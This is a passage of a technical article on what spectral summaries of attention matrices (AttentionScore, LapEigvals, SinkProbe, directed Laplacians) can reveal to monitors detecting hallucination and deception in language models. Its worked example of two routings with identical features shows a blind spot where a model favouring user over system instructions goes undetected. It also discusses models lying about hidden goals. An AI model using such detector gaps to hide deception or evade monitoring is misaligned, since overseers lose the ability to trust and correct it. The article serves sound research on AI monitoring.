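# What spectral summaries of transformer internals can and cannot reveal to a monitor

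## Attention matrices, weight matrices and the idea of a spectral summary

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Almost all of these models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, and many of the matrices have millions of entries. A spectral summary replaces one such matrix with a short list of numbers computed from its eigenvalues or singular values, two standard measures of what a matrix does to the vectors it multiplies. Researchers have proposed these lists as warning signs of invented facts, invalid reasoning, faulty tool calls and poor training, but their usefulness depends on what information about the matrix they leave out.

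### What an attention head computes

A transformer represents each token as a vector, its hidden state, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a multi-layer perceptron, which processes information within one position of the text, and an attention component, which moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). The attention component consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned weights. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model used in recent monitoring research, has 32.

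A head multiplies every hidden state by three weight matrices to give each token three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It uses the queries and keys only to compute attention weights. The head takes the dot product of token i's query with token j's key and divides it by the square root of the number of dimensions in these vectors, so that the scores do not grow with that number. Softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each exponential by the row's total. The result is the attention matrix, A, whose entry in row i, column j is the weight token i gives to token j. No entry is negative, and each row sums to 1.

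Models that generate text from left to right add a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

Take the text "the cat sat". Suppose the query of "cat" scores 1.1 against "the", 0.7 against itself and 2.0 against "sat". The mask deletes the 2.0, although it is the highest of the three. Exponentiating the other two gives about 3 and 2, so "cat" puts weight 0.6 on "the" and 0.4 on itself. With made-up scores for "sat" as well, the whole matrix might be:

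| | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **sat** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so the top-left entry is always 1. All entries above the diagonal are zero, which makes the matrix lower triangular. The diagonal entries (1, 0.4 and 0.2) are each token's attention weight on itself.

The head passes on a weighted sum of value vectors. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then "sat" receives 0.3 of the first, 0.5 of the second and 0.2 of the third, for a total of (0.5, 0.7). *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a convex combination, which means the result always lies within the region the value vectors enclose. Another weight matrix maps the result back to the size of a hidden state, and the model adds it to the hidden state of "sat".

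In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) conclude from this arithmetic that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. Replacing the three value vectors above with any others leaves A unchanged. A summary of A, and any detector that relies on it, can therefore reflect content only indirectly, through whatever the queries and keys picked up.

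The same table is also a graph. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as a node and each non-zero weight as a directed edge. "The cat sat" gives six edges: three loops from a token to itself, and one edge each from "cat" to "the" (0.6), from "sat" to "the" (0.3) and from "sat" to "cat" (0.5). Each edge points from the attending token to the token it attends to, and information flows the opposite way. No edge runs from an earlier token to a later one, so only the loops lead back to the token they start from.

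### Eigenvalues, singular values and the Laplacian

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes both its length and its direction. An eigenvector is a non-zero vector that the matrix only scales, possibly reversing its direction, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. *Scientific Computing*, a set of lecture notes by Heath, gives the example of the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). It sends (1, 1) to (2, 2), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. It leaves (−1, 1) unchanged, so (−1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. After ten applications, the first vector is 1,024 times as long and the second is still the same. Eigenvalues are therefore useful for describing what happens when the same matrix is applied repeatedly. They can also be complex numbers. Heath's matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) rotates every vector by a right angle, and its eigenvalues are the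 imaginary numbers i and −i.

Singular values describe what a matrix does when it is applied once. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular outputs, and the singular values are the stretching factors along those directions. They can be computed by multiplying the matrix by its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged), finding the eigenvalues of the product and taking their square roots.

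For a symmetric matrix such as Heath's first example, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, here 2 and 1. In general, the two can differ greatly. The online tutorial *Eigenvalues and Singular Values* shows this with a family of matrices, one of which has rows (0, 10) and (0.1, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, but its singular values are 10 and 0.1. Applying the matrix once to (0, 1) gives (10, 0), which is ten times as long, and applying it again gives back (0, 1). The eigenvalues reflect this return after two applications but not the tenfold stretch after the first.

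A matrix's eigenvalues and singular values are guaranteed to agree in magnitude only when the matrix is "normal", meaning that multiplying it by its transpose gives the same product in either order. A causally masked attention matrix is normal only if every token attends to itself alone. For any head that moves information between tokens, eigenvalues and singular values are therefore different summaries, and a researcher has to choose between them.

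In theory, singular values suit a standard transformer better than eigenvalues, because the model applies each head's matrix once per pass and never to its own output. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) makes this point against earlier work that treated attention as a graph or as a process repeated over many steps. The objection is to how that work interprets eigenvalues. An eigenvalue could still correlate with errors even if nothing in the model repeats, and only experiments can show whether it does.

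The third definition comes from graph theory. A graph Laplacian is a degree matrix minus a matrix of edge weights, where the degree matrix has each node's total edge weight on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If an undirected edge of weight 0.5 joins two nodes, each node has degree 0.5, and the Laplacian has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). It sends (1, 1) to zero and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. If the edge's weight drops to 0.05, the second eigenvalue drops to 0.1, and if the edge is removed, it drops to 0. This second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler value, measures how well connected an undirected graph is. An attention graph is directed, so what its Laplacian's eigenvalues mean depends on whether a token's degree counts the attention it gives or the attention it receives, and on whether the weights in the two directions are first averaged to make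 the graph undirected.

### Three kinds of matrix, three kinds of question

Researchers compute spectra from attention matrices, from hidden states and from weight matrices.

A transformer computes new attention matrices for every input. In principle, they could show whether an answer drew on a document the user supplied or mostly on the model's own preceding words, and whether a few tokens received most of the attention (some tokens, called attention sinks, do so regardless of their meaning). They describe only how information moves between positions, so they don't show what the multi-layer perceptrons do.

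Hidden states are also new for every input, and they carry content, so they are a natural place to look for signs that a model represents a sentence it has just written as being false. If the hidden states of a text at one layer are stacked into a matrix, with one row per token, its singular values measure how evenly the vectors spread over the available directions, but not which directions those are. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every singular value the same, but it would break a classifier trained to use one particular direction, such as one that separates true statements from false ones.

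Weight matrices stay fixed once training ends. Since the same weights produce a model's true and false answers, a spectrum of the weights alone cannot show whether an individual answer is true. It could reveal how well the model as a whole was trained, which is the use proposed for a number called the tail exponent, or whether somebody altered the model after training.

In an early use of a spectral summary, Elhage and colleagues tried to identify which heads in a one-layer model copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the model more likely to produce that token next. The matrix describing this effect has a row and a column for each of about 50,000 vocabulary entries, or some 2.5 billion numbers per head, so they looked at its eigenvalues instead. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying, which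 agreed with inspection by hand.

They also explained why the measure does not prove copying. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, but its second diagonal entry is −1, so the second token lowers its own score. Positive eigenvalues guarantee copying on average, but not for any particular token. The summary worked in that study because the researchers could check it against the full matrix, whereas a monitor usually uses a summary to avoid examining the full matrix.

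### Who the monitor is and what it can reach

Here, a monitor is a person or program that reads a model's internals during or after a run and flags suspect behaviour. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model, including systems that read only the text.

Reading a model's internals requires access that most outsiders lack. Users of closed models see only text and perhaps a few probabilities. In *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, ffabffrasca noted in 2026 that ChatGPT exposed log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. A monitor cannot reconstruct an attention matrix from these, so it must be run by the developer, use a model with downloadable weights, or rely on a proxy. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev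 and colleagues (2026) use a proxy. They feed the source document and another model's finished answer to a small open model and read the small model's attention. This can work for checking an answer against a document, since all the evidence is in the text, but it cannot reveal what the original model internally represented as true.

Some internals are harder to get than others, even for a developer with full access. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveyed 20 methods that read or alter a model's internals and found that an ordinary run already stores nearly everything they need in memory. Attention weights are the exception, because popular serving software uses FlashAttention, which computes attention in small tiles and discards the weights as it goes. The full matrix therefore never exists in the graphics card's main memory. The monitoring that has reached production uses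 probes, which are small classifiers trained on internal activations rather than attention weights. Google has deployed probes to detect misuse of Gemini, and Anthropic has tested cascades of them on live traffic.

The weights are discarded because of their size. An input of 1,000 tokens yields a million-entry matrix for every head in every layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,152 matrices with about 1.15 billion entries, a little under half of them zeros from the mask. According to Volodichev and colleagues, the attention matrices of a single 32-head layer take up about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000. Keeping the ten largest eigenvalues per head would leave 11,520 numbers for the 1,000-token input, a reduction of 100,000 to one.

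A summary of only a few numbers can still take a lot of computation. Volodichev and colleagues sort attention statistics by how much extra work they require. The attention weight each token places on itself takes only one lookup per token. The total attention a token receives takes a second pass over all the scores, because no weight in a row is final until the head has processed the whole row. Some graph measures need the entire matrix in memory. Their code slowed Qwen3-8B by 16% at 2,000 tokens and by 1.4% at 35,000 when it computed the statistics behind five published detectors, none of which needs the full matrix. A full set of singular values takes more computation, since the standard algorithms start from the complete matrix and their running time grows with the cube of its width.

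### Hallucination, faulty computation and deception

A model can produce the same false sentence for different reasons. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and have produced something plausible. It may have had access to negative evidence but agreed with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. A monitor that reads the model's internals might tell these causes apart, but only if its designers know which one they are testing for.

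Binkowski and colleagues adopt a definition of hallucination as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but they use a looser one in practice. They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, grade answers to quiz and reading questions, and counted the incorrect answers as hallucinations. A detector trained on such labels learns to predict whether an answer is wrong, whatever the cause of the error.

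Faulty computation means that the model has what it needs but uses it incorrectly, for example by making an arithmetic error, taking an invalid step in a proof or passing the wrong argument to a software tool. It can be hard to separate from hallucination, since an arithmetic error also produces a false statement. It is easier to distinguish from deception. Under the grading instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), miscalculations, misreadings and unsupported inferences do not count as deception unless there is evidence of deliberate misleading.

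Deception has no agreed definition. Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically induces false beliefs, which includes hallucination. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as a reproducible pattern in which a signal induces a false belief, the recipient acts on it and the signaller stands to gain. Hollinsworth and colleagues set aside intent and gain, and look for statements that the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence that the model believes a fact: the preceding text clearly establishes it, the model states it once the pressure to lie is gone, or training must have instilled it. Leaving out misleading truths is a real weakness of their definition, but it is still the most useful of the three for judging a detector, because it depends on something that ought to be present inside the model when the statement is made.

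Hollinsworth and colleagues set a hard test by comparing two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, when only one of them is lying. A reader of the text cannot distinguish the two, and neither can a proxy model, because it receives the same words in both cases and so computes the same attention matrices.

### How to read a detector's score

Most detectors give each case a number, and most papers grade them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector gives three false answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible false-true pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

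Other papers report Cohen's d, the distance between two group means in units of their pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a statistical primer, warns that these labels are arbitrary. They also overstate how well a monitor could tell the two groups apart. *Investigative Interviewing Research*, a paper on methods for questioning suspects, calculates that with a medium effect, liars and truth tellers overlap by about 80%, and a randomly chosen liar and truth teller fall in the right order only 63.8% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.638. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and a d of 2 to about 0.92.

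AUROC does not depend on how common the bad cases are, which makes results comparable across datasets but can make a detector look more ready for use than it is. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can catch 90% of bad cases while raising false alarms on 5% of good ones. If it screens 10,000 transcripts, ten of which are deceptive, it catches nine, and a reviewer has to find those nine among roughly 500 false alarms.

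## Eigenvalues of a causally masked attention matrix

Because of the causal mask, the eigenvalues of an attention matrix can be read directly from its diagonal, where each entry is a token's attention weight on itself.

The eigenvalues of any triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix M if Mx = λx for some non-zero vector x. Subtracting λ from each diagonal entry of M then gives a new matrix that sends x to zero. A square matrix sends some non-zero vector to zero exactly when its determinant is zero, so the eigenvalues are the values of λ for which the new matrix has determinant zero. If M is lower triangular, so is the new matrix, and only the first entry of its first row can differ from zero. Its determinant is therefore that entry times the determinant of the smaller triangular matrix left after deleting the first row and column. Repeating this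 step down the diagonal gives the product (m₁₁ − λ)(m₂₂ − λ)(m₃₃ − λ)…, which is zero exactly when λ equals one of M's diagonal entries.

The matrix for "the cat sat" therefore has eigenvalues 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The weights below the diagonal (0.6, 0.3 and 0.5) have no effect on them. If all the attention from "sat" to "cat" went to "the" instead, the row for "sat" would change from (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) to (0.8, 0, 0.2), but the eigenvalues would stay the same. The first token's eigenvalue is 1 for every head and every text. Since each row sums to 1, the eigenvalues also show how much attention each token gives to earlier tokens (0.8 for "sat"), but not how that attention is divided among them.

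### AttentionScore

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) uses these eigenvalues to detect hallucinations. Its AttentionScore starts from the logarithm of the attention matrix's determinant. The determinant is the product of the self-attention weights, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. For "the cat sat", the natural logarithms are 0, −0.92 and −1.61, which sum to −2.53. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.84 and keeps longer texts from scoring lower simply because they have more negative terms. The method then combines the scores of a layer's heads into one number and compares it with a threshold, so it needs no trained classifier.

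The score is also quick to compute. Sriramanan and colleagues ran it on all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B in 0.22 seconds per example. A companion score, which uses the singular values of the hidden states, took 2.72 seconds.

The stated motivation for both scores is that eigenvalues and singular values capture interactions between the representations of different tokens. This is reasonable for the hidden-state score, whose singular values depend on the angles between the tokens' vectors, but much less convincing for AttentionScore, which uses only the entries where a token attends to itself. The logarithm also gives most of the influence to tokens with almost no self-attention, because a drop from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the score as much as a drop from 1 to 0.1.

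### LapEigvals

The eigenvalues of the attention graph's Laplacian add no information beyond those of A if a token's degree is the total attention it gives. Every degree is then 1, so the Laplacian is the identity matrix minus A, and each of its eigenvalues is 1 minus a self-attention weight. For "the cat sat", the eigenvalues are 0, 0.6 and 0.8.

For this reason, Binkowski and colleagues based their 2025 method, LapEigvals, on the attention each token receives. They sum the token's column of the attention matrix A and divide by the number of non-zero entries. Softmax gives every visible token some weight, so this is the number of tokens that can see it, including itself, which is T − i + 1 for token i in a text of T tokens. These averages are the diagonal entries of the degree matrix, which is zero elsewhere. Subtracting A, which is lower triangular, leaves a lower triangular matrix, so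 the eigenvalues are again the diagonal entries. Each one is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) had already used that average in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* to find tokens that attract attention from the whole text, and it has since become known as the sink score. The 2025 paper does not mention this connection. In a follow-up, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) write each LapEigvals eigenvalue as the sink score minus the self-attention weight. They print the divisor as T − i, which would be zero for the last token. Gu and colleagues use T − i + 1, which matches the LapEigvals definition.

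Because the average includes the token's own weight, the sign of the eigenvalue is easier to interpret after separating that weight out. Suppose a token gives itself weight a, and the n tokens after it give it an average weight r. Its eigenvalue is then

n/(n + 1) × (r − a).

A token's eigenvalue is positive when the average attention it receives from later tokens, r, exceeds its attention to itself, a. The first token can attend only to itself, so a is 1. Since r cannot exceed 1, the first token's eigenvalue is never positive. The last token has no later tokens, so n is 0 and its eigenvalue is 0.

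LapEigvals sorts the eigenvalues of each head and keeps the k largest, with k between 5 and 100. It joins the values from all heads and layers, compresses them to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression classifier on the result. Sorting discards the token positions, so a value of 0.2 might belong to a word in the question, a comma or part of the answer. Each eigenvalue is also a token's sink score minus its self-attention weight, so a token with 0.5 for both gets the same value, 0, as a token with 0.01 for both.

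Keeping only the largest eigenvalues can also discard the first token's eigenvalue, even when that token receives nearly all the attention. For example, in a text of 1,000 tokens where every later token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.05 to itself, the first token has a sink score of 0.9 and an eigenvalue of about −0.1. No other token's eigenvalue can be below −0.05, so the first token's ranks last, and LapEigvals drops it even with k at 100. The remaining eigenvalues may still reflect the concentration indirectly, since attention given to the first token is not available to the others.

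### Two routings with one spectrum

These features can be identical for two heads that move information differently. Let A and A′ be two attention matrices for a text of four tokens. Token 1 stands for a system instruction, set by the developer, and token 2 for a user instruction, although real instructions would take many tokens each. A and A′ have the same first two rows.

| Attention given by | to token 1 (system) | to token 2 (user) | to token 3 | to token 4 |
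|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token 1, both matrices** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Token 2, both matrices** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Token 3 in A** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Token 3 in A′** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Token 4 in A** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Token 4 in A′** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In A, token 3 attends mainly to the system instruction, and token 4 gives the user instruction twice the weight of the system instruction. A′ reverses both weightings. The difference at token 4 matters most for what the model writes next, because the model predicts the next token from the last position.

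The diagonals are identical, so both matrices have eigenvalues 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, and both have an AttentionScore of −0.93. For LapEigvals, the first column of A sums to 1 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.3, and the first column of A′ sums to 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.3. The other columns agree as well, which makes every further step the same for both matrices:

| | Self-attention weight | Sink score | LapEigvals eigenvalue |
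|---|---|---|---|
| **Token 1** | 1 | 2.3 / 4 = 0.575 | −0.425 |
| **Token 2** | 0.4 | 1.1 / 3 = 0.367 | −0.033 |
| **Token 3** | 0.2 | 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 | −0.05 |
| **Token 4** | 0.3 | 0.3 / 1 = 0.3 | 0 |

A′ is A with 0.2 of token 3's attention moved from the system instruction to the user instruction, and 0.2 of token 4's moved the other way. The diagonal doesn't change, and neither do the column sums, because each instruction still receives the same total attention. Moving any other amount would also leave both unchanged, as long as no weight becomes negative. Even with every self-attention weight and sink score, and their positions, a monitor could determine only that token 4 gives the system instruction between 0 and 0.6 of its attention.

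This can happen only in texts of at least four tokens, because with three, the self-attention weights and sink scores determine the whole matrix. Longer texts leave more of the matrix undetermined, since the number of free weights grows with the square of the number of tokens, while the two lists grow only linearly. At 1,000 tokens, the matrix has 499,500 free weights, and the two lists together fix 1,997 independent quantities.

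A monitor can therefore learn from these features how much tokens rely on themselves, how much attention the most popular tokens collect, and whether a head concentrates its attention or spreads it out. It cannot learn which token read from which. If the question is whether the model is following the user against the developer, the missing information is the part that matters. (The singular values of A and A′ do differ, so the limit belongs to these particular summaries.)

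In practice, a detector combines features from hundreds of heads, and a change of routing in one layer alters the hidden states that later layers use. The features of the later heads might therefore differ even if those of the first head do not. But the construction does not guarantee this, and a monitor that relied on it would detect the change of routing only through its side effects.

### Attention sinks

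In most heads of a large model, one token gets nearly all the weight in the attention matrix. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of all attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token on a typical prompt. That token is usually a special marker for the beginning of the text, with no meaning of its own.

The attention sink hardly depends on the content of the text. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token's sink score exceeded 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on 64-token pieces of ordinary text, and 91% had one on random strings of tokens. The sink vanished only when the text was a single token repeated, because every copy then has the same hidden state and attention doesn't concentrate on any one of them.

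Sinks appear only after the first layers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first two layers of Llama-2-7B attend mostly to recent tokens, while deeper layers concentrate on the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that this change happens around layer 2 in the same model, where the first token's hidden state also develops an abnormally large norm. Gu and colleagues found the same growth in LLaMA3-8B, but the first token's value vectors were short. Its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so it attracts their attention, but its short value vectors add little to their outputs.

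This combination lets a head leave the hidden state almost unchanged. Softmax forces each token's weights to sum to 1, even when no earlier token contains useful information, but the head adds almost nothing if the weight goes to a token with a value vector close to zero. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and to the first token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector of any token and the first token had the shortest.

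Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training small models with an extra key in each head, attached to a value vector of zero. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key. When they lengthened the attached value vector, the sink moved back to the first token. They also trained billion-parameter models without requiring attention weights to sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2%, and the models predicted text nearly as well. These experiments are strong evidence that normalisation is a main cause of sinks.

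*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need an attention sink to solve some tasks. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model gives an ordinary token substantial weight where the output should be zero, that token's value vector must be almost zero, so the model cannot include the token's content in the average at the trigger. To make its error arbitrarily small, the model must therefore put almost all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. Attention without normalisation can solve the same task without a sink. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

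A second explanation is that each attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors, and too much mixing over many layers makes them hard to distinguish. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much more widely when they removed the beginning-of-text marker. The two explanations are compatible, since an inactive head doesn't mix the vectors.

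A head could also avoid mixing without a sink if every token attended to itself. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) found that heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal made up 9.5% of the heads in Gemma 7B but only 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B. Such heads are probably rare because they need larger query and key weights, which training usually penalises. To create a sink, all queries have to match one key, whereas a diagonal pattern needs each query to match its own key and no other. In a simplified case with 100 mutually perpendicular tokens, Súkeník and colleagues calculate that the diagonal pattern needs query and key weights ten times the size of those for a sink.

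These two ways of idling give very different eigenvalues. If every token attends only to itself, all the eigenvalues are 1 and AttentionScore is 0, its highest possible value. In a head with a strong sink, all the eigenvalues except the first are close to 0 and the score is very low. A head that mixes as much as possible can also have a low score. In a 1,000-token text, AttentionScore is −5.9 both for a head that spreads attention evenly over all visible tokens and for a head in which every token after the first gives 99.73% of its attention to the first token and 0.27% to itself. The sink scores separate these two heads, because the first token scores 0.0075 with even attention and 0.997 with the sink.

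### SinkProbe

SinkProbe, the detector in the 2026 follow-up to LapEigvals, uses the sink scores directly, without subtracting self-attention. It sorts each head's scores, keeps the k largest and trains a logistic regression classifier on the values from all heads. The first token now usually ranks first instead of last. SinkProbe scored higher than earlier attention-based detectors, including LapEigvals, in 23 of 28 model-dataset combinations.

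Sinks other than the beginning-of-text marker also carry some of the signal. In Llama 3.2-3B, the highest-ranked sink was nearly always in the prompt, but sinks ranked third and lower fell increasingly often in the model's answer, especially on school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved markedly as k rose from 2 to 5. When Binkowski and colleagues added a penalty that pushes unneeded coefficients to zero, the SinkProbe classifier kept only 1% to 4% of its features, for example 38 out of 6,720 for Llama 3.2-3B on the mathematics problems.

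They conclude that the informative sinks are those with large value vectors. An ordinary sink has a short value vector and so barely affects the computation, but a sink with a long one adds the same large vector at many positions. For the tokens that the classifier relied on, they compared the length of the attention output between hallucinated and correct answers. On two datasets with Llama 3.2-3B, the difference peaked in the middle layers, where the classifier's coefficients were also largest. On this account, hallucination goes with heads that draw on very few tokens but still add large vectors to the hidden states, rather than with heads that add almost nothing.

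The evidence for this is suggestive at best. It consists of two curves across the layers that rise together in places and diverge in others, and the authors warn that it does not establish a cause. SinkProbe also does not take value vectors as input, so it can only favour heads and ranks where high sink scores tend to coincide with long value vectors. A much better test would be to shorten the value vectors of those sinks and then count the hallucinations.

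Text length and formatting could also explain part of the signal. The top-ranked sinks are mostly special markers, spaces, punctuation and answer-format tokens, so the scores could change just because a model formats its wrong answers differently from its correct ones. Sink scores also depend on length. In a head that spreads its attention evenly, the first token scores 0.29 in a 10-token text and 0.0075 in a 1,000-token one. Gu and colleagues therefore fix the length when they compare models. SinkProbe's inputs vary in length, and wrong answers may well be longer or shorter than correct ones.

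A rule about sinks may also fail when applied to a different model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to a particular set of components and finds that other models form sinks without one or another of them. Ran-Milo notes that some designs, including models with gated attention, have no sinks.

Adding the value vectors to SinkProbe's features would not necessarily recover the routing. If the value vectors are the same in both cases, multiplying each sink score by the length of the token's value vector gives identical results for A and A′, even though the heads' outputs differ. For example, with value vectors (1, 0) for the system instruction, (0, 1) for the user instruction and zero for the other two tokens, the head passes (0.2, 0.4) to token 4 under A and (0.4, 0.2) under A′. These outputs have the same length, so a monitor would have to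 look at their direction to tell them apart.

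## Laplacians for directed graphs and what the causal mask does to them

The causal mask reduces each LapEigvals eigenvalue to the difference between two numbers for one token. Other Laplacians, designed for directed graphs, have eigenvalues that measure how easily a walk along the edges gets from one part of the graph to another. A monitor could use this measure, because a bottleneck between a document and an answer would suggest that the answer hardly drew on the document. But the standard version fails on causal attention, and every fix has a drawback.

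### Chung's Laplacian

The standard definition comes from Chung (2005), in *Laplacians and the Cheeger Inequality for Directed Graphs*. It starts from a random walk that moves from node u to node v with probability P(u, v). If every node can reach every other, the walk has exactly one stationary distribution φ, a set of probabilities that one more step leaves unchanged, and φ is positive at every node. With Φ as the diagonal matrix of these probabilities and Pᵀ as the transpose of P, the Laplacian is

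L = I − ½ (Φ^½ P Φ^−½ + Φ^−½ Pᵀ Φ^½).

The off-diagonal entry for u and v is minus the average traffic between them, ½ (φ(u)P(u, v) + φ(v)P(v, u)), divided by the square root of φ(u)φ(v). The matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.

The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ, is tied to bottlenecks. Split the nodes into two groups, and divide the traffic from one group to the other by the stationary probability of the less probable group. The Cheeger constant h is the lowest value that any split gives. Traffic is the same in both directions, since otherwise probability would build up on one side. Chung proves the Cheeger inequality for directed graphs:

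h²/2 ≤ λ ≤ 2h.

A small λ therefore guarantees that a bottleneck exists, and a large λ guarantees that none does.

On a ring of three nodes where the walk always moves from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1, the stationary distribution φ is one third at each node, the Cheeger constant h is 1, and the eigenvalues of the Laplacian L are 0, 1.5 and 1.5. Reversing the ring swaps P and Pᵀ but leaves L unchanged. Li and Zhang prove more generally, in *Random Walks on Digraphs, the Generalized Digraph Laplacian and the Degree of Asymmetry*, that if a walk differs from its time reversal, infinitely many directed graphs share its Laplacian and Cheeger constant, because any weighted average of the walk and its reversal has the same ones. Chung's Laplacian depends on edge direction through φ, but it averages the probability flow in the two directions between each pair of nodes.

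Reachability alone doesn't guarantee a usable number either. Chung describes a ring in which every node also has an edge back to the first. Each node has half the stationary probability of the one before it, so with 20 nodes the last has a probability of about one in a million. In related graphs, λ also becomes exponentially small.

### The walk ends at the first token

An attention matrix looks like a natural candidate for P because its entries are non-negative and each row sums to 1. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*. A walker at token i moves to token j with probability equal to the attention weight from i to j, and several steps trace indirect attention through intermediate tokens. The researchers use the stationary distribution, which they call TokenRank, to measure each token's overall importance.

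This worked well in vision models, where image patches can attend to each other in both directions. When Erel and colleagues removed the most important patches first, DINOv2's classification accuracy fell faster if they ranked patches by TokenRank than if they ranked them by total attention received. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.64 for TokenRank and 0.71 for total attention, where a lower area means a faster fall. They warn, however, that an attention matrix may lack a unique stationary distribution.

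Causal attention has a unique one, but it is useless. The rows for "the cat sat" were (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). A walker who starts on "sat" is on "the" with probability 0.3 after one step, 0.66 after two and 0.9997 after ten. The stationary probabilities must satisfy

φ(sat) = 0.2 φ(sat),

φ(cat) = 0.4 φ(cat) + 0.5 φ(sat).

The first equation forces φ(sat) to be 0, and the second then forces φ(cat) to be 0, so all the probability is on "the". Chung's formula divides by the square root of each φ, which is zero for two of the three tokens. Chung also defines an unnormalised Laplacian, Φ − ½ (ΦP + PᵀΦ), which involves no division. For a causal head, this is the zero matrix whatever the attention weights are, because φ is nonzero only for the first token, which attends only to itself.

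The same happens in every causal head, including heads without an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the first token's special position to the mask, which lets every later token attend to the first token but prevents attention from updating it with information from other tokens. The mask therefore makes the first token an absorbing state of a random walk, which a walker can enter but not leave. An attention sink, by contrast, comes from training. *ASAP* (2026), a paper on pruning, describes it as a relaxed absorbing state, which gathers probability over successive layers without trapping all of it.

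Reversing the walk, so that it moves from a token to those that read it, doesn't help, because the walk then ends at the last token instead. *Commute Graph Neural Networks* (2024) builds a different directed Laplacian around commute time, the average number of steps to go from one node to another and back. In a causal graph this is infinite for every pair of tokens, because a walk can't return to a token it has left.

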